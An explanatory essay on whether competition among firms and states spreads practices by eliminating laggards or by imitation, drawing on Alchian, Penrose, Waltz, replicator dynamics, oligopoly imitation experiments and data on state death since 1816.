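# Elimination versus emulation in competition among states and firms

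## What are elimination and emulation, and where does the question come from?

Elimination and emulation are two ways competition can change a population of states or firms. Under elimination, a practice becomes rarer because the states or firms that use it cease to exist as independent units. Under emulation, a practice becomes more common because existing states or firms copy it from others ("copying" and "imitation" mean the same thing here). The practice may be a technology, a form of organization, a policy or a way of fighting. Economists and students of international relations have used both mechanisms to explain why competitors often become alike. The same question now arises about AI companies and about governments that compete over AI.

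### Four routes to the same result

In a town with ten bakeries, some have an efficient new oven and some have an old one. Elimination happens when the old-oven bakeries go bankrupt and close, and emulation happens when their owners see a rival's new oven and order one. Customers may also drift toward the cheaper bread, so the new-oven bakeries grow while the others shrink but stay open. This is reallocation, in which a practice gains a larger share of the total because its users grow in sales, territory or population. Home-grown improvement happens when a baker who has never seen the new oven works out a better design alone. Emulation and home-grown improvement together make up within-unit change, which is any change that a surviving state or firm makes.

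Whichever of these happened, a visitor who returns after ten years finds more of the town's bread coming out of efficient ovens.

States have the same four routes, with conquest or absorption in place of bankruptcy. Here, a state dies when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. If a state loses a province but survives, the loss counts as reallocation.

The phrase "survival of the fittest" blurs these distinctions. The historian Richard Hofstadter attributed to the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller the remark that a large business grows by "merely a survival of the fittest", much as a gardener gets a splendid rose by sacrificing the early buds around it. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, reports that the economist Edith Penrose cited the remark as a warning. It treats the big company's growth, which is reallocation, and the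 loss of the buds, which is elimination, as one process. It also leaves out firms that survive by copying a competitor, which is common. And "survival" can refer to a firm or to its practices. When a bakery closes, its old oven goes with it, but when the baker buys a new oven, the bakery survives and the old practice ends.

The term "selection" is similarly loose. It can mean any process in which variants become more or less common because some succeed more than others, so a claim that "selection" produced a result is incomplete until someone says whether the losers died, shrank or copied the winners.

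A change is deliberate if somebody chose it with its effects in mind, and blind if nobody did. Elimination can be deliberate, as when the gardener removes buds from the rose. Copying can also be blind to some degree, since a baker might copy everything a successful rival does, including the colour of the awning, without knowing which part brings in the customers.

### Alchian's answer to a dispute about profit

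The economic version of the question grew out of a finding about how businessmen set prices. Textbooks assumed that firms maximize profit by comparing the extra cost of each unit with the extra revenue it brings. In 1939 Robert Hall and Charles Hitch reported that businessmen instead set prices by a rule of thumb based on full costs. Their report set off a long controversy. Some historians place Armen Alchian's contribution near its end, as Levallois (2008) notes in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*.

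Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, conceded more than the critics had asked for, arguing that "maximize profit" cannot guide action under uncertainty. Each possible action has a range of possible outcomes, and because these ranges overlap, nobody can pick the most profitable action in advance. He proposed studying results instead of motives. Firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their reasoning. To survive, a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, not earn the largest possible profit, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if every runner loafs.

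Alchian isolated the mechanism by imagining a case without foresight. Thousands of travellers set out from Chicago and choose their roads at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict that all the traffic will soon be on it, because everyone else will have run out of fuel. If somebody moves the petrol to another road, some stranded travellers start again and the pattern of traffic changes, though no traveller has changed route.

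In a second example, closer to real policy, wages rise and every businessman tells a survey that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour for each unit of capital now have lower costs than the rest and are more likely to survive. The average ratio of labour to capital therefore falls among the remaining firms, as the textbook predicts, even though every survey answer was true. Alchian said explicitly that his prediction was about the set of firms and did not require any single firm to change.

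This is pure elimination, and Alchian was careful not to read too much into survival. He borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is level with the other player again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm that has lasted a century may therefore have been lucky, and nobody can rule that out without knowing how many firms started and what risks they took.

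Alchian thought that real firms, unlike his travellers, act with purpose, and in the second half of the article he added purpose back in, chiefly as imitation. People notice what successful enterprises have in common, associate it with their success, and copy it. He explained the conventional markup, the orthodox accounting ratio and the "proper" advertising budget as copies of past successes that had become rules. Managers copy because they have no clear test of a good decision, conditions keep changing, and their standing relative to competitors is what counts. Copying also spares them blame, since a departure from custom that fails looks inexcusable. Because people copy badly, they sometimes stumble on something better than the original, which others then copy.

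He gave trial and error a smaller role. A nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can climb to the top of one rock, but it may have to descend before it can reach the top of the mound. Similarly, a firm that improves by small steps may have to do worse for a while before it can reach its best position. If conditions keep changing, the firm also cannot tell whether its last step helped.

The article also describes reallocation, in which firms that happen to be closer to the new best position "grow relative to other firms and become the prevailing type". All four routes therefore appear within its eleven pages, but Alchian had little reason to distinguish between them. He wanted to show that an economist can predict which kinds of firm will prevail after a change in wages or taxes, and that prediction doesn't depend on whether the other firms closed, shrank or copied the prevailing ones.

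In his closing analogy, imitation, innovation and positive profits are the counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. Imitation passes on successful practices, and profit determines which practices survive. Imitation needs its own role because a bankruptcy removes a bad practice without creating another user of a good one. But the analogy fits emulation awkwardly. Heredity passes traits to new organisms, whereas a firm that copies changes during its own lifetime, often by adopting a practice from the rival that threatens it, which an organism cannot do.

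### Penrose's objection

Edith Penrose, who later wrote a well-known theory of how firms grow, replied in 1952 with *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm*. Darwin's mechanism depends on organisms producing more offspring than can survive, so that even small differences decide which ones live. One of Penrose's objections was that people start firms when they see a reason to, and nothing in "the reproductive processes of firms" guarantees a constant surplus over the number that can survive. Without that surplus, competition may be slack enough for badly adapted firms to last for years. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, quotes Penrose's passage on reproduction and adds that it applies with even more force to states.

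Penrose also objected that the analogy leaves out people's intentions. According to Levallois, she accepted that an analogy can enliven dull writing, but held that it explains something only if the two processes have enough in common. She argued that businessmen seek profits on purpose, and that a theory of the firm that leaves this out lacks its best explanation. She thought that calling an innovation a chance mutation leaves it unexplained, whereas anyone can understand it as an attempt to do something. Her last worry was political, that talk of natural laws gives the growth of large companies an "aura of 'naturalness'" and draws attention away from the decisions and public policies that produced it.

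The complaint about motives is partly unfair to Alchian, who had said plainly that purposeful behaviour exists and that his random travellers were only a device. The complaint about births weakens his case more, but only one part of it. If nothing guarantees a surplus of firms, closures may be too few, or too loosely related to performance, to pull the average toward good practice. Copying doesn't require a surplus, because an owner who wants more money can copy a better method even when the firm is in no danger of closing. On Penrose's premises, then, the spread of good practice depends more on what survivors do, and how much more has to be measured. Levallois reports that toward the end of her life Penrose praised the growth of evolutionary thinking in economics and told the economist Geoffrey Hodgson that she had revised her opinion.

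### Waltz carries the argument to states

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is the founding work of neorealism, a theory that explains the behaviour of states chiefly by the absence of any government above them. Waltz faced a problem much like Alchian's. As Rendall recounts, scholars increasingly doubted by the 1970s that a government could count as a single rational actor, which threatened any theory that needed rational governments. Economists had already found a way around this problem. One of them, Stephen Enke, observed that nobody credits the houseflies inside a warm house on a cold night with unusual powers of analysis, since equally clever flies are dying outside. Waltz did not cite Alchian, Enke or Milton Friedman's version of the argument, but Rendall finds their influence unmistakable because Waltz compared states with firms in a market throughout.

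John Mearsheimer, a leading realist of the generation after Waltz, reads him the same way in *Reckless States and Realism* (2009). On this reading, Waltz expected states to ignore balance-of-power logic fairly often, and to suffer for it when they did. Waltz told a conference in Aberystwyth in 2008 that he did not like the word "rationality".

In the central sentence, on page 118 of his book, Waltz wrote that if some states do relatively well, others "will emulate them or fall by the wayside". The word "or" joins two different mechanisms. A state that emulates others gives up its old practice but keeps its independence, while a state that falls by the wayside loses some or all of its standing, and its old practice declines or disappears with it. The sentence would be true whether every laggard copied and survived or every laggard died without copying. Only a laggard that neither copied nor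 suffered would be evidence against it.

"Fall by the wayside" can mean death or decline, and Rendall's examples show how much these differ. Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands all dropped out of the competition among great powers but still exist as states. In the terms used above, they declined through reallocation but were not eliminated.

Waltz named two channels through which the pressure works, competition and socialization. In Rendall's summary, competition weeds out the unfit, and socialization leads states to imitate the successful. But Waltz counted some imitation as an effect of competition, including the spread of the Prussian general staff system, which other powers copied after Prussia's victories. His example of socialization was the Soviet government, which flouted diplomatic conventions after the revolution but soon followed them. The two channels therefore do not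 correspond to elimination and emulation, and "competition" in Waltz is not a synonym for state death. For Waltz, the fear of falling behind was itself a reason to copy. The threat of elimination can therefore matter even in a period when no state dies.

Waltz predicted from this that competitors would grow alike. Contending states would adopt the military innovations of the most capable one, until their weapons and even their strategies looked much the same. But similarity is weak evidence of copying, because eliminating states that differed would also produce it. Waltz said better evidence would be widespread imitation among competing states over a number of years. He admitted that checking this against history is difficult, partly because conditions inside each state also shape its policy. If a government fails to copy a successful rival, the theory may be wrong, or a hostile parliament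 may have prevented the change.

A simpler problem, which Waltz recognized, is that states die far less often than firms. Rendall lists Norway, Niger and North Korea among the survivors, which suggests that states can survive with a very wide range of policies. Waltz answered that bankruptcies are also rare in an industry with a few large firms, yet the firms' fortunes rise and fall, and that the same is true of great powers. Rendall rightly calls this a good reply, but it changes the test from survival to whether a state reaches the top rank and stays there, which is a claim about reallocation.

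Biologists measure how common a trait is by counting the organisms that carry it. Among firms and states, the size of the carrier matters too. Corner shops outnumber Walmarts, but Walmart does more to shape retailing. Rendall adds that a state can pass on its traits by "having babies", as Britain did when its colonies became the United States, or by "having students", meaning states that copy it, and that students matter more in world politics. Nationalism helped Napoleonic France conquer half of Europe. Germany then copied it, unified, and eclipsed France, so nationalism spread even though the state that first adopted it fell behind.

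### Ten firms and one average

A numerical example can show the difference between the routes exactly. Suppose an industry has ten firms of equal size, five with a productivity of 100 and five with a productivity of 120, so the average is 110. Some years later the average is 116. At least three different histories could explain the increase.

Three of the weak firms may have closed and been replaced by three new firms with a productivity of 120, leaving two firms at 100 and eight at 120, with an average of 116. Or three of the weak firms may have copied the strong ones and reached 120, which gives the same average. Or the strong firms' share of the market may have risen from 50% to 80% without any firm closing, opening or changing its productivity. Then the average, weighted by market share, is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 120, which is also 116.

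Economists separate such histories with a decomposition, an accounting method that splits the change in an average into parts. Write $s_{i0}$ and $s_{i1}$ for firm $i$'s share of the market at the start and at the end, $p_{i0}$ and $p_{i1}$ for its productivity at those dates, and $P_0$ and $P_1$ for the industry averages weighted by share. The symbol $\Delta$ means the end value minus the start value. Let $C$ be the firms present at both dates, $N$ the firms that entered and $X$ the firms that exited. Then

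$$P_1 - P_0 = \sum_{C} s_{i0}\,\Delta p_i + \sum_{C} \Delta s_i\,(p_{i0} - P_0) + \sum_{C} \Delta s_i\,\Delta p_i + \sum_{N} s_{i1}\,(p_{i1} - P_0) - \sum_{X} s_{i0}\,(p_{i0} - P_0)$$

In words, the change in the average is the sum of five parts:

- Within-unit change: how much each surviving firm improved, weighted by its share at the start.
- Reallocation: how much share moved toward survivors that were above average at the start, and away from those below it.
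- A cross term, which is positive when the firms that improved also grew.
- Entry, which is positive when the new firms are better than the old average.
- Exit, which is positive when the firms that closed were worse than the old average.

The formula is an identity, so it holds for any numbers. Evidence can't confirm or refute it, and it doesn't explain why anything happened.

In the first history, each closed firm had a tenth of the market and was 10 points below the average, so the three exits add 3 points. Each entrant has a tenth of the market and is 10 points above the old average, so the three entries add another 3. In the second history, three firms, each with a tenth of the market, improve by 20 points, so the within-unit term is 6. In the third, strong firms 10 points above the average gain 30% of the market, which adds 3 points, and weak firms 10 points below it lose 30%, which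 adds another 3. The whole 6-point gain is reallocation.

| What happened | Within-unit | Reallocation | Cross term | Entry | Exit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three weak firms close, three strong firms open | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Three weak firms copy the strong | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Strong firms' share rises from 50% to 80% | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Three weak firms close, strong firms take their customers | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

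The last row is a variant of the first in which no new firms enter, and it is closer to what happens when one state annexes another. The effect of elimination depends on who takes over the customers or territory of those eliminated. If the customers of the three closed firms had spread evenly over the seven survivors, the average would have risen only to about 114.3.

The cross term is zero in every row because no firm in the table both improves and changes size, as real firms do. Suppose one weak firm copies the strong ones, rises from 100 to 120, and then wins customers from the other weak firms, so that its share grows from 10% to 15%. The industry average rises by 3 points. The within-unit term is 2, the reallocation term is zero, and the cross term is 1. The cross term would be zero if the firm had only copied or only grown, and there is no neutral way to assign it to one or the other.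 Some economists avoid it by using the average of the starting and final values as weights, which gives 2.5 points of within-unit change and 0.5 of reallocation. The same data can therefore produce different splits, which matters when comparing measured decompositions across countries.

An observer who has only the two averages, 110 and 116, cannot tell which history took place. Even a complete survey at both dates could not distinguish the first two histories, because both end with two firms at 100 and eight at 120. The observer needs a record that follows each firm by name and shows whether the three firms that used to be weak are the same three that are now strong. Such a record is hard to compile because firms and states merge, split and change their names.

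Even with perfect records, the within-unit term measures only how much the surviving firms changed, not where the change came from. If the three weak firms had copied nobody and each had found its own improvement worth 20 points, the term would still be 6. Evidence of copying has to come from other sources, such as who visited whom, who hired whose engineers, and whether the new method reproduces the original's quirks as well as its strengths. The entry term has the same weakness, since the founders of the three new firms may well have learned the method by working for one of the old ones.

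Within-unit change can also conceal elimination one level down. A company that closes its worst factory improves by eliminating the factory. Rendall argues that something equivalent happens in democracies, where elections remove politicians whose foreign policy voters find too dangerous. This makes the state more cautious than competition among great powers alone would. The state has survived and changed its behavior, but it changed because some of its politicians were voted out and replaced.

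## If the winning practice spreads either way, why does the route matter?

The route doesn't matter for some purposes. Under a few assumptions, elimination and copying spread a practice along the same curve, so anyone who only wants to know which practice will prevail, and how soon, can use one equation for both.

### One equation, two derivations

Take a large population in which a share $x$ of the units (firms or states) uses practice A and the rest use practice B. Suppose that no unit ever changes its practice, but that each year a fraction $d_A$ of A's users and a larger fraction $d_B$ of B's users die. A new unit fills every vacant place and takes over the practice of an existing unit drawn at random, which is A with probability $x$. A's share therefore loses $d_A x$ through deaths and gains $x$ times all the deaths in the population. Writing $x'$ for the yearly change in $x$,

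$$x' = -d_A x + x\,[\,d_A x + d_B(1-x)\,] = (d_B - d_A)\,x(1-x)$$

Now suppose instead that nobody dies. Each year every unit meets another at random and compares profits, which are $\pi_A$ for A's users and a lower $\pi_B$ for B's. A unit that has done worse copies the other with a probability proportional to the gap, $k(\pi_A - \pi_B)$. A share $1-x$ of the units use B, and each of them meets a user of A with probability $x$, so

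$$x' = k(\pi_A - \pi_B)\,x(1-x)$$

Both results have the form $x' = r\,x(1-x)$, the replicator equation of evolutionary theory for two practices. They differ only in $r$, which under elimination is the gap between two death rates, and under copying is the chance that a unit copies a better practice when it meets one. Either way, the spread is slow at first, fastest when half the population has the winning practice, and slow again at the end.

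Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, gave an argument for the copying rule that doesn't depend on its mathematical convenience. He considered people who repeatedly choose among actions with uncertain payoffs, remember only the latest round, and can observe one other person. Among rules that never lower the expected payoff, whatever the actions are worth, the best is to copy only people who did better, with a probability proportional to how much better they did. If everyone in a large population does this, the shares of the different actions approximately follow a year-by-year version of the replicator equation.

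A simpler rule, copying anyone who did better, can spread the worse practice. Suppose a safe practice always earns 20, while a risky one earns 100 four times in ten and otherwise nothing, for an average of 40. When users of the two meet, the safe one has done better 60% of the time, so more people switch to the safe practice than away from it. The proportional rule corrects this by making copying more likely when the gap in earnings is larger. If a gap of 100 makes copying certain, the safe user switches in 32% of meetings and the risky user in 12%.

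Schlag also describes a rule in which people ignore how much others earned. The worse a person's own result, the more likely they are to drop their practice and copy that of whoever they meet. This rule leads to the same equation, and it works like elimination except that people switch practices instead of dying.

So the two routes match if $r$ is the same for both and stays constant, newcomers and copiers draw on the whole population at random, and they reproduce the practice intact. The population must also be large. The textbook *Agent-Based Evolutionary Game Dynamics* treats equations of this kind as good approximations when there are many units and each revises its choice rarely. Finally, one unit's choice must not change what the others earn. Several of these conditions fail at once among five great powers or three airlines.

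### Centuries or decades

Even where the curve is the same, the speed can differ greatly. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of A's users to B's users grows at the rate $r$. For A to spread from 10% to 90% of the population, this ratio must rise from 1:9 to 9:1, an 81-fold increase. Since $\ln 81 \approx 4.4$, that takes about $4.4/r$ years, or about 220 years with an annual advantage of 2% and 22 years with one of 20%.

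The algebra doesn't imply that copying is faster than elimination. Shops can close within months, while an officer corps may take a generation to admit that a foreign army is better. But elimination can go no faster than units die, while the speed of copying depends on how often units look at each other and how ready they are to switch.

Data on the first of these ceilings exist for small societies. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, collected extinction rates for groups in New Guinea, where wars between clans were frequent and often destroyed the losing clan. One of their strongest cases was the Mae Enga, studied by the anthropologist Mervyn Meggitt. According to Turchin's summary in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, 18% of Mae Enga clans disappeared in each 25-year generation, and rates across all the peoples in the data ranged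 from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%.

If clans with an inferior practice disappear at the median rate and clans with the better practice never do, which is a very generous assumption, then $r$ is about 0.7% a year. By the formula above, the better practice then takes about 600 years to go from 10% of clans to 90%. It takes about 290 years at the highest rate in the data and nearly 7,000 at the lowest. If half the losses at the median rate are bad luck unrelated to the practice, the 600 years become 1,200. Any change that spread through such a region within a century or two must have had some other cause.

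Turchin, who studies how large states arose, adds that scale makes the problem worse. Clans that fight each other mostly speak the same language and share most of their customs, so a war between them does not test what they share. Whole language groups rarely vanish in New Guinea, which still has more than a thousand languages. On the Eurasian steppe, by contrast, flat country let one language group after another displace its predecessors over thousands of kilometres. Small groups can therefore die out often while the larger groups that carry the practice in question almost never do.

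Boyd and Richerson's *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* models how norms can spread when groups copy each other instead of eliminating each other. It extends the copying model that produces the replicator equation in a single population to a set of groups whose members can also observe their neighbours. The norm in question benefits a group once most members follow it, but a lone follower has little reason to adopt it. Collins, in *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, gives their example of a norm about drinking, a habit with bad long-term consequences that some people disregard. If one group has the better norm, its members visibly do better, and people in the neighbouring group begin to copy them. Once enough people have done so, the norm sustains itself there, and the next group starts to copy it. In the model, norms can spread this way rapidly under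 plausible conditions, without any group dying out.

In a rough calculation, ten clans stand in a row and only the first has the better norm. Each of the others takes 22 years to copy it, starting when its neighbour has finished. Nine of the ten would have the norm after 176 years, compared with 600 years if it spread by extinction at the median New Guinea rate. But the 22-year figure assumes an advantage of 20%, whereas the extinction rates come from fieldwork. Boyd and Richerson's result also shows only that fast spread is possible, and it depends on people being able to see that their neighbours are better off and connect this with the norm.

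### What disappears with the loser

When a bakery closes, its old oven, good rye recipe, opening hours and rude service all go with it. Elimination acts on all of a firm's traits together, including those nobody has noticed or could describe. Valuable habits can therefore vanish with a firm that fails, while harmless or even harmful ones spread because they belong to a winner. Copying can transfer traits separately. Santana, Patel and colleagues (2016) point out that less successful groups typically adopt only some of a successful group's traits, and that the group's success may not explain which ones they adopt. Their example is religious syncretism, in which people combine elements of different faiths.

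Copying in pieces allows useful norms that arose in different groups to be combined in one group, as Boyd and Richerson also found in their model. If one bakery has the better oven and another the better recipe, a baker who can look into both kitchens can have both. If one bakery instead drives the other out of business, either the oven or the recipe is lost unless somebody reinvents it. But a copier can copy only what he can see. If the oven worked because of a flour supplier that no visitor had heard about, elimination would favour the right combination of oven and flour, and copying would miss it.

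When a group is eliminated, how much knowledge is lost depends on what happens to its members. When a defeated Mae Enga clan broke up, most of its members joined other clans where they had relatives, presumably taking much of what they knew with them. Laid-off engineers also take their knowledge with them when a rival hires them. The loss is greatest when the knowledge was in organizational routines that no single member could reproduce elsewhere.

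The route matters most when conditions change, as they would if the petrol in Alchian's story of the travellers were moved to another road. In the replicator equation, a practice whose share has fallen to exactly zero stays there whichever route removed it, because there is nobody left to inherit it from or to copy. But a firm that gave up a practice to copy a rival still has people who remember the old one, and perhaps the old equipment, so it can go back. If the firm closed instead, it can't revive its method, and its former competitors may never have known how that method worked.

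### Why copying the winner can make everyone poorer

The derivations assumed that one unit's choice doesn't affect the others' earnings. That is false when there are only a few competitors, and copying the most successful one can then lead to an outcome that none of them would choose.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, have no costs, and face a price equal to 100 minus their total output. If each produces 33.3, the price is 33.3 and each earns 1,111. This is the Cournot outcome, named after Augustin Cournot, who analysed such markets in 1838. Neither firm can earn more by changing its output alone. If one firm raises its output to 40, the price drops to 26.7. That firm then earns 1,067, less than before, but its rival earns only 889. If the rival copies whichever firm earned more, it also raises its output to 40, and each firm earns 800.

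| Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 1,111 |
| 40 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 1,067 | 889 |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 800 | 800 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | 50 | 5 | 225 | 250 |

Both firms sell at the same price, so as long as that price is above cost, whoever sells more earns more. Firms therefore copy each increase in output until the price falls to cost and neither earns a profit. The last row shows why they stay there. A firm that cuts its output from 50 to 45 raises its profit from zero to 225, but the firm that stayed at 50 earns 250, so nobody copies the cut.

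Fernando Vega-Redondo proved the general result in 1997. As *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 1997) describes it, identical firms copy last period's most profitable output whenever they can change, and occasionally one picks an output at random. As these random choices become rarer, the market spends almost all its time at the competitive outcome, where price equals cost. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2004) extended the theorem to a wider class of games, including the use of a shared resource such as a fishery, and contests in which rivals spend money to win a prize, which are closer to the competition among states. Copying the winner is also hard to exploit. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010) showed that in many symmetric two-player games hardly any other rule can beat it, so the copier keeps up with its rival even as both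 get poorer.

Elimination can reward the same aggression. Milton Friedman conjectured that the firms that survive are those that behave as if they maximized profit. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (1989) showed that this is not generally true when firms have market power. A firm can give up some profit, reducing its own chance of survival, and still outlast profit-maximizing competitors by hurting them more than itself. Economists call such behaviour spiteful. It would achieve nothing in a market with thousands of sellers, because no single firm can move the price.

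Spite can spread by either route, but the results are very different. If a firm in the example needs 900 a year to stay open, the firm that raises its output to 40 earns 1,067 and survives, while its rival earns 889 and closes. The survivor then has a monopoly, and its best choice is to produce 50 at a price of 50, for a profit of 2,500. If the rival had been able to stay open and copy, the price would have fallen to 20 and then further. The same opening move can therefore end with a monopoly or with a price near zero, depending on whether the loser closes or copies. A firm with foresight also has much more reason to start a price war when it expects its rival to close than when it expects its rival to copy.

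### Laboratory markets

Huck and colleagues tested the copying result with 120 people at Humboldt University in Berlin. Groups of four played for money as firms in one market for 40 periods. Total output would be 79.2 in the Cournot outcome and 99 in the competitive one. When players knew how the market worked but saw only their rivals' total output, production averaged 84.3 over the last 35 periods. When they could also see what each rival had produced and earned, it rose to 90.7. Among players who knew nothing about the market, the same extra information raised output from 102.1 to 146.7, well past the competitive level, and they lost money in almost every period. The experimenters suspected that this last group was confused, so they ran another version in which players learned a few basic facts about the market. Output in that version was 105.1.

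Nobody in these groups managed to collude for long. This is hard to reconcile with the usual view in competition policy that firms find it easier to keep prices high when they can watch each other closely. But only a few players did nothing but copy the winner. Most of those who could calculate their best output moved at least part of the way toward it, and many drifted toward their rivals' average. It is hard to predict the outcome of such a mixture from how each rule works alone. *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* shows that in certain games a population that combines two learning rules almost always reaches an equilibrium that a population using one rule almost never reaches.

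Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2005), in *Imitation*, tested whether it matters whom people copy. In theory, it matters more than how they copy. Someone who copies a direct competitor is drawn toward high output, for the reason given above. Someone who copies a firm in the same position in a different market is not, because the copier can see that a firm that overproduces does worse than its counterparts in other markets. The experiment had 162 players in markets of three, over 60 periods. In the second half, players who saw only their direct competitors earned 605 on average, those who saw only their counterparts in other markets earned 805, and those who saw both earned 691. At the Cournot outcome, they would have earned 900.

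The results fall in the order the theory predicts, but the gaps between them are smaller than predicted. In simulations, players that usually copied the most successful action they saw earned only 205 when they watched their competitors. About a tenth of the human players almost always copied the winner. Human players also copied more when they watched direct competitors, which is where copying reduced their earnings most.

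The result is fragile in theory. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, showed that it no longer holds if firms' costs differ even slightly, though the competitive outcome still predicted behaviour well in their experiments. Memory also undermines it. According to *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory*, firms that remember even one earlier period can settle at a range of outputs, because each firm can compare its profit with its own past profits as well as with its rivals'.

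A much longer experiment suggests that people do eventually make that second comparison. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013) had 72 people play in markets of two or three firms for 1,200 periods of four seconds each. For the first 50 periods, about the length of earlier experiments, players copied the most profitable rival and output rose, as Vega-Redondo's theorem predicts, but after that output began to fall. In two-firm markets, median output per firm was 4.54 in the first 50 periods, between the Cournot level of 3 and the competitive level of 6. By the last 50 periods it had fallen to 0.40, and median profit had risen from 24 to 69, almost the maximum. Three-firm markets changed in the same way but more slowly, and most stopped well short of full collusion.

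The players had not worked out the theory of the market, as very few could identify the best reply to the Cournot outcome when Friedman and colleagues questioned them afterwards. They had stopped copying the winner and begun to match what their rivals did, whether or not it had been profitable. To some extent they also continued any change that had raised their own profit and reversed any that had lowered it. *Through Trial & Error to Collusion* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 1998) had already shown that this kind of trial and error can by itself lead firms to collude. Matching helps sustain collusion because when a firm raises its output, its rival soon does the same, which removes the gain.

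The players had time for all of this because nobody could go bankrupt. Friedman and colleagues gave every player a small income even at the competitive outcome, so players who drove each other's profits down in the first few minutes stayed in the market and could cut back over the hundreds of periods that followed.

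## How often have states been eliminated, and which ones?

Elimination can spread a practice among states only if states die fairly often and the deaths fall mainly on those with worse practices. In the replicator equation, the effect depends on the gap between the death rates of states with good and bad practices. Even if a twentieth of all states died every year, neither practice would gain if both groups died at the same rate. The gap would also be too small to matter if only badly run states died, but just one every century.

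### One death every three years

Scholars of international relations have often assumed that survival is a state's first goal, but Fazal's *State Death in the International System* (2004) was the first systematic study of how often states die and why. This section uses her definition of state death, which covers some occupations as well as annexations. In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), she counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths, although the United States did not want either country's territory.

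Between 1816 and 1945, by her count, a state disappeared every three years on average, when the world had about a third as many states as now. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently.

One death every three years among roughly 65 states is a death rate of about 0.5% a year, or 12% per 25-year generation. That is within the range Soltis and colleagues found for clans in New Guinea. Even if only states with an inferior practice died, the better practice would take nearly 900 years to spread from 10% to 90% of states. Death is also less final for states than for firms. About half of the states that died violently after 1816 later came back, as Poland did after more than a century.

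Published totals differ because scholars disagree about which polities were states. The most widely used list, from the Correlates of War project, includes a polity before 1920 only if both Britain and France had diplomatic missions there. Fazal explains in *State Membership in the International System* that for her 2007 book she also included polities that had signed treaties of alliance, commerce or navigation with Britain or France, which added a number of states and gave many others an earlier starting date. Griffiths and Butcher used broader criteria in *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset* (2013) and counted 363 states since 1816, including 100 new cases. The second version of their dataset, introduced in *States and their International Relations Since 1816* (2020), has 482.

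These choices affect the death rate as well as the number of states. Britain signed treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab but never opened missions there, a slight that Fazal says often preceded invasion. A list that requires missions leaves out many of the states that colonial powers were about to conquer, and so makes elimination look rarer than it was. The death rate also depends on which states are in the denominator. Nearly half of the states that existed in 1816 have since disappeared, according to the publisher's description of Fazal's *State Death*. That figure follows one group of states for two centuries, while the quarter given above counts only violent deaths, among all the states that existed up to 1945.

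After 1945 violent state death almost stopped. North Vietnam conquered South Vietnam in 1975, but when Iraq tried to annex Kuwait in 1990, a US-led coalition drove it out. Invaders more often changed a country's government and left its borders alone, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary in 1956. Fazal attributes the decline mainly to an international norm against conquest, which the United States helped write into the UN Charter and had the power to enforce. She adds that nuclear weapons made great-power war more frightening and that trade gave countries access to resources without conquest. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, doubts that the norm explains the change, because seizures of small areas have not declined.

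Whatever the cause, badly run states now face much less danger from outside. Fazal cites the political scientist Boaz Atzili's work on how fixed borders affect weak states. The dictator Mobutu Sese Seko could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army to defend Zaire's borders. Penrose had raised the same possibility for badly run firms.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raised the possibility that conquest would return. In *Conquest Is Back* (2025), Fazal called the invasion an outlier because Russia tried to capture an entire sovereign country. But she warned that other powers may be more tempted by wars of conquest if Russia gets to keep parts of Ukraine, especially if the transfer wins international recognition. In *Might Unmakes Right* (2025), Hathaway and Shapiro see a broader erosion of the norm against force and point to President Trump's threats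 to use force for territorial claims. If such fears come true, the sizes of states may change well before their number does, since a Ukraine that lost provinces but kept its own foreign policy would still count as a surviving state.

### Dangerous neighbours

Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states, after allowing for power, alliances and changes after the Second World War. The relationship between power and survival was tenuous. She used event history analysis, which estimates how a characteristic affects a surviving state's risk of death.

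Fazal explains the danger to buffer states as a problem of trust. Each rival fears that the other will take the country between them and gain strength and a better position, and neither can credibly promise not to. Each may therefore prefer to take it first, even if both would have been content to leave it independent. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795, and Japan annexed Korea after wars with China and Russia.

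These deaths were far from random, but they depended more on geography than on how well the states were governed. If rivals are as likely to surround a good government as a bad one, the deaths of buffer states remove the same proportion of each and do not widen the gap between their death rates. Rendall quotes John Setear's comparison of Belgium and Norway, which Germany conquered in the Second World War, with Switzerland and Sweden, which it did not. It is hard to believe that the second pair had conducted their foreign policies so much better. France, a great power, also fell.

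Rendall also notes that state deaths cluster around the Franco-Prussian War and the two world wars, with long quiet periods in between. Because of this clustering, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent deaths would. When one army overruns six countries in a year, their deaths are closer to a single test of that army than to separate tests of six governments.

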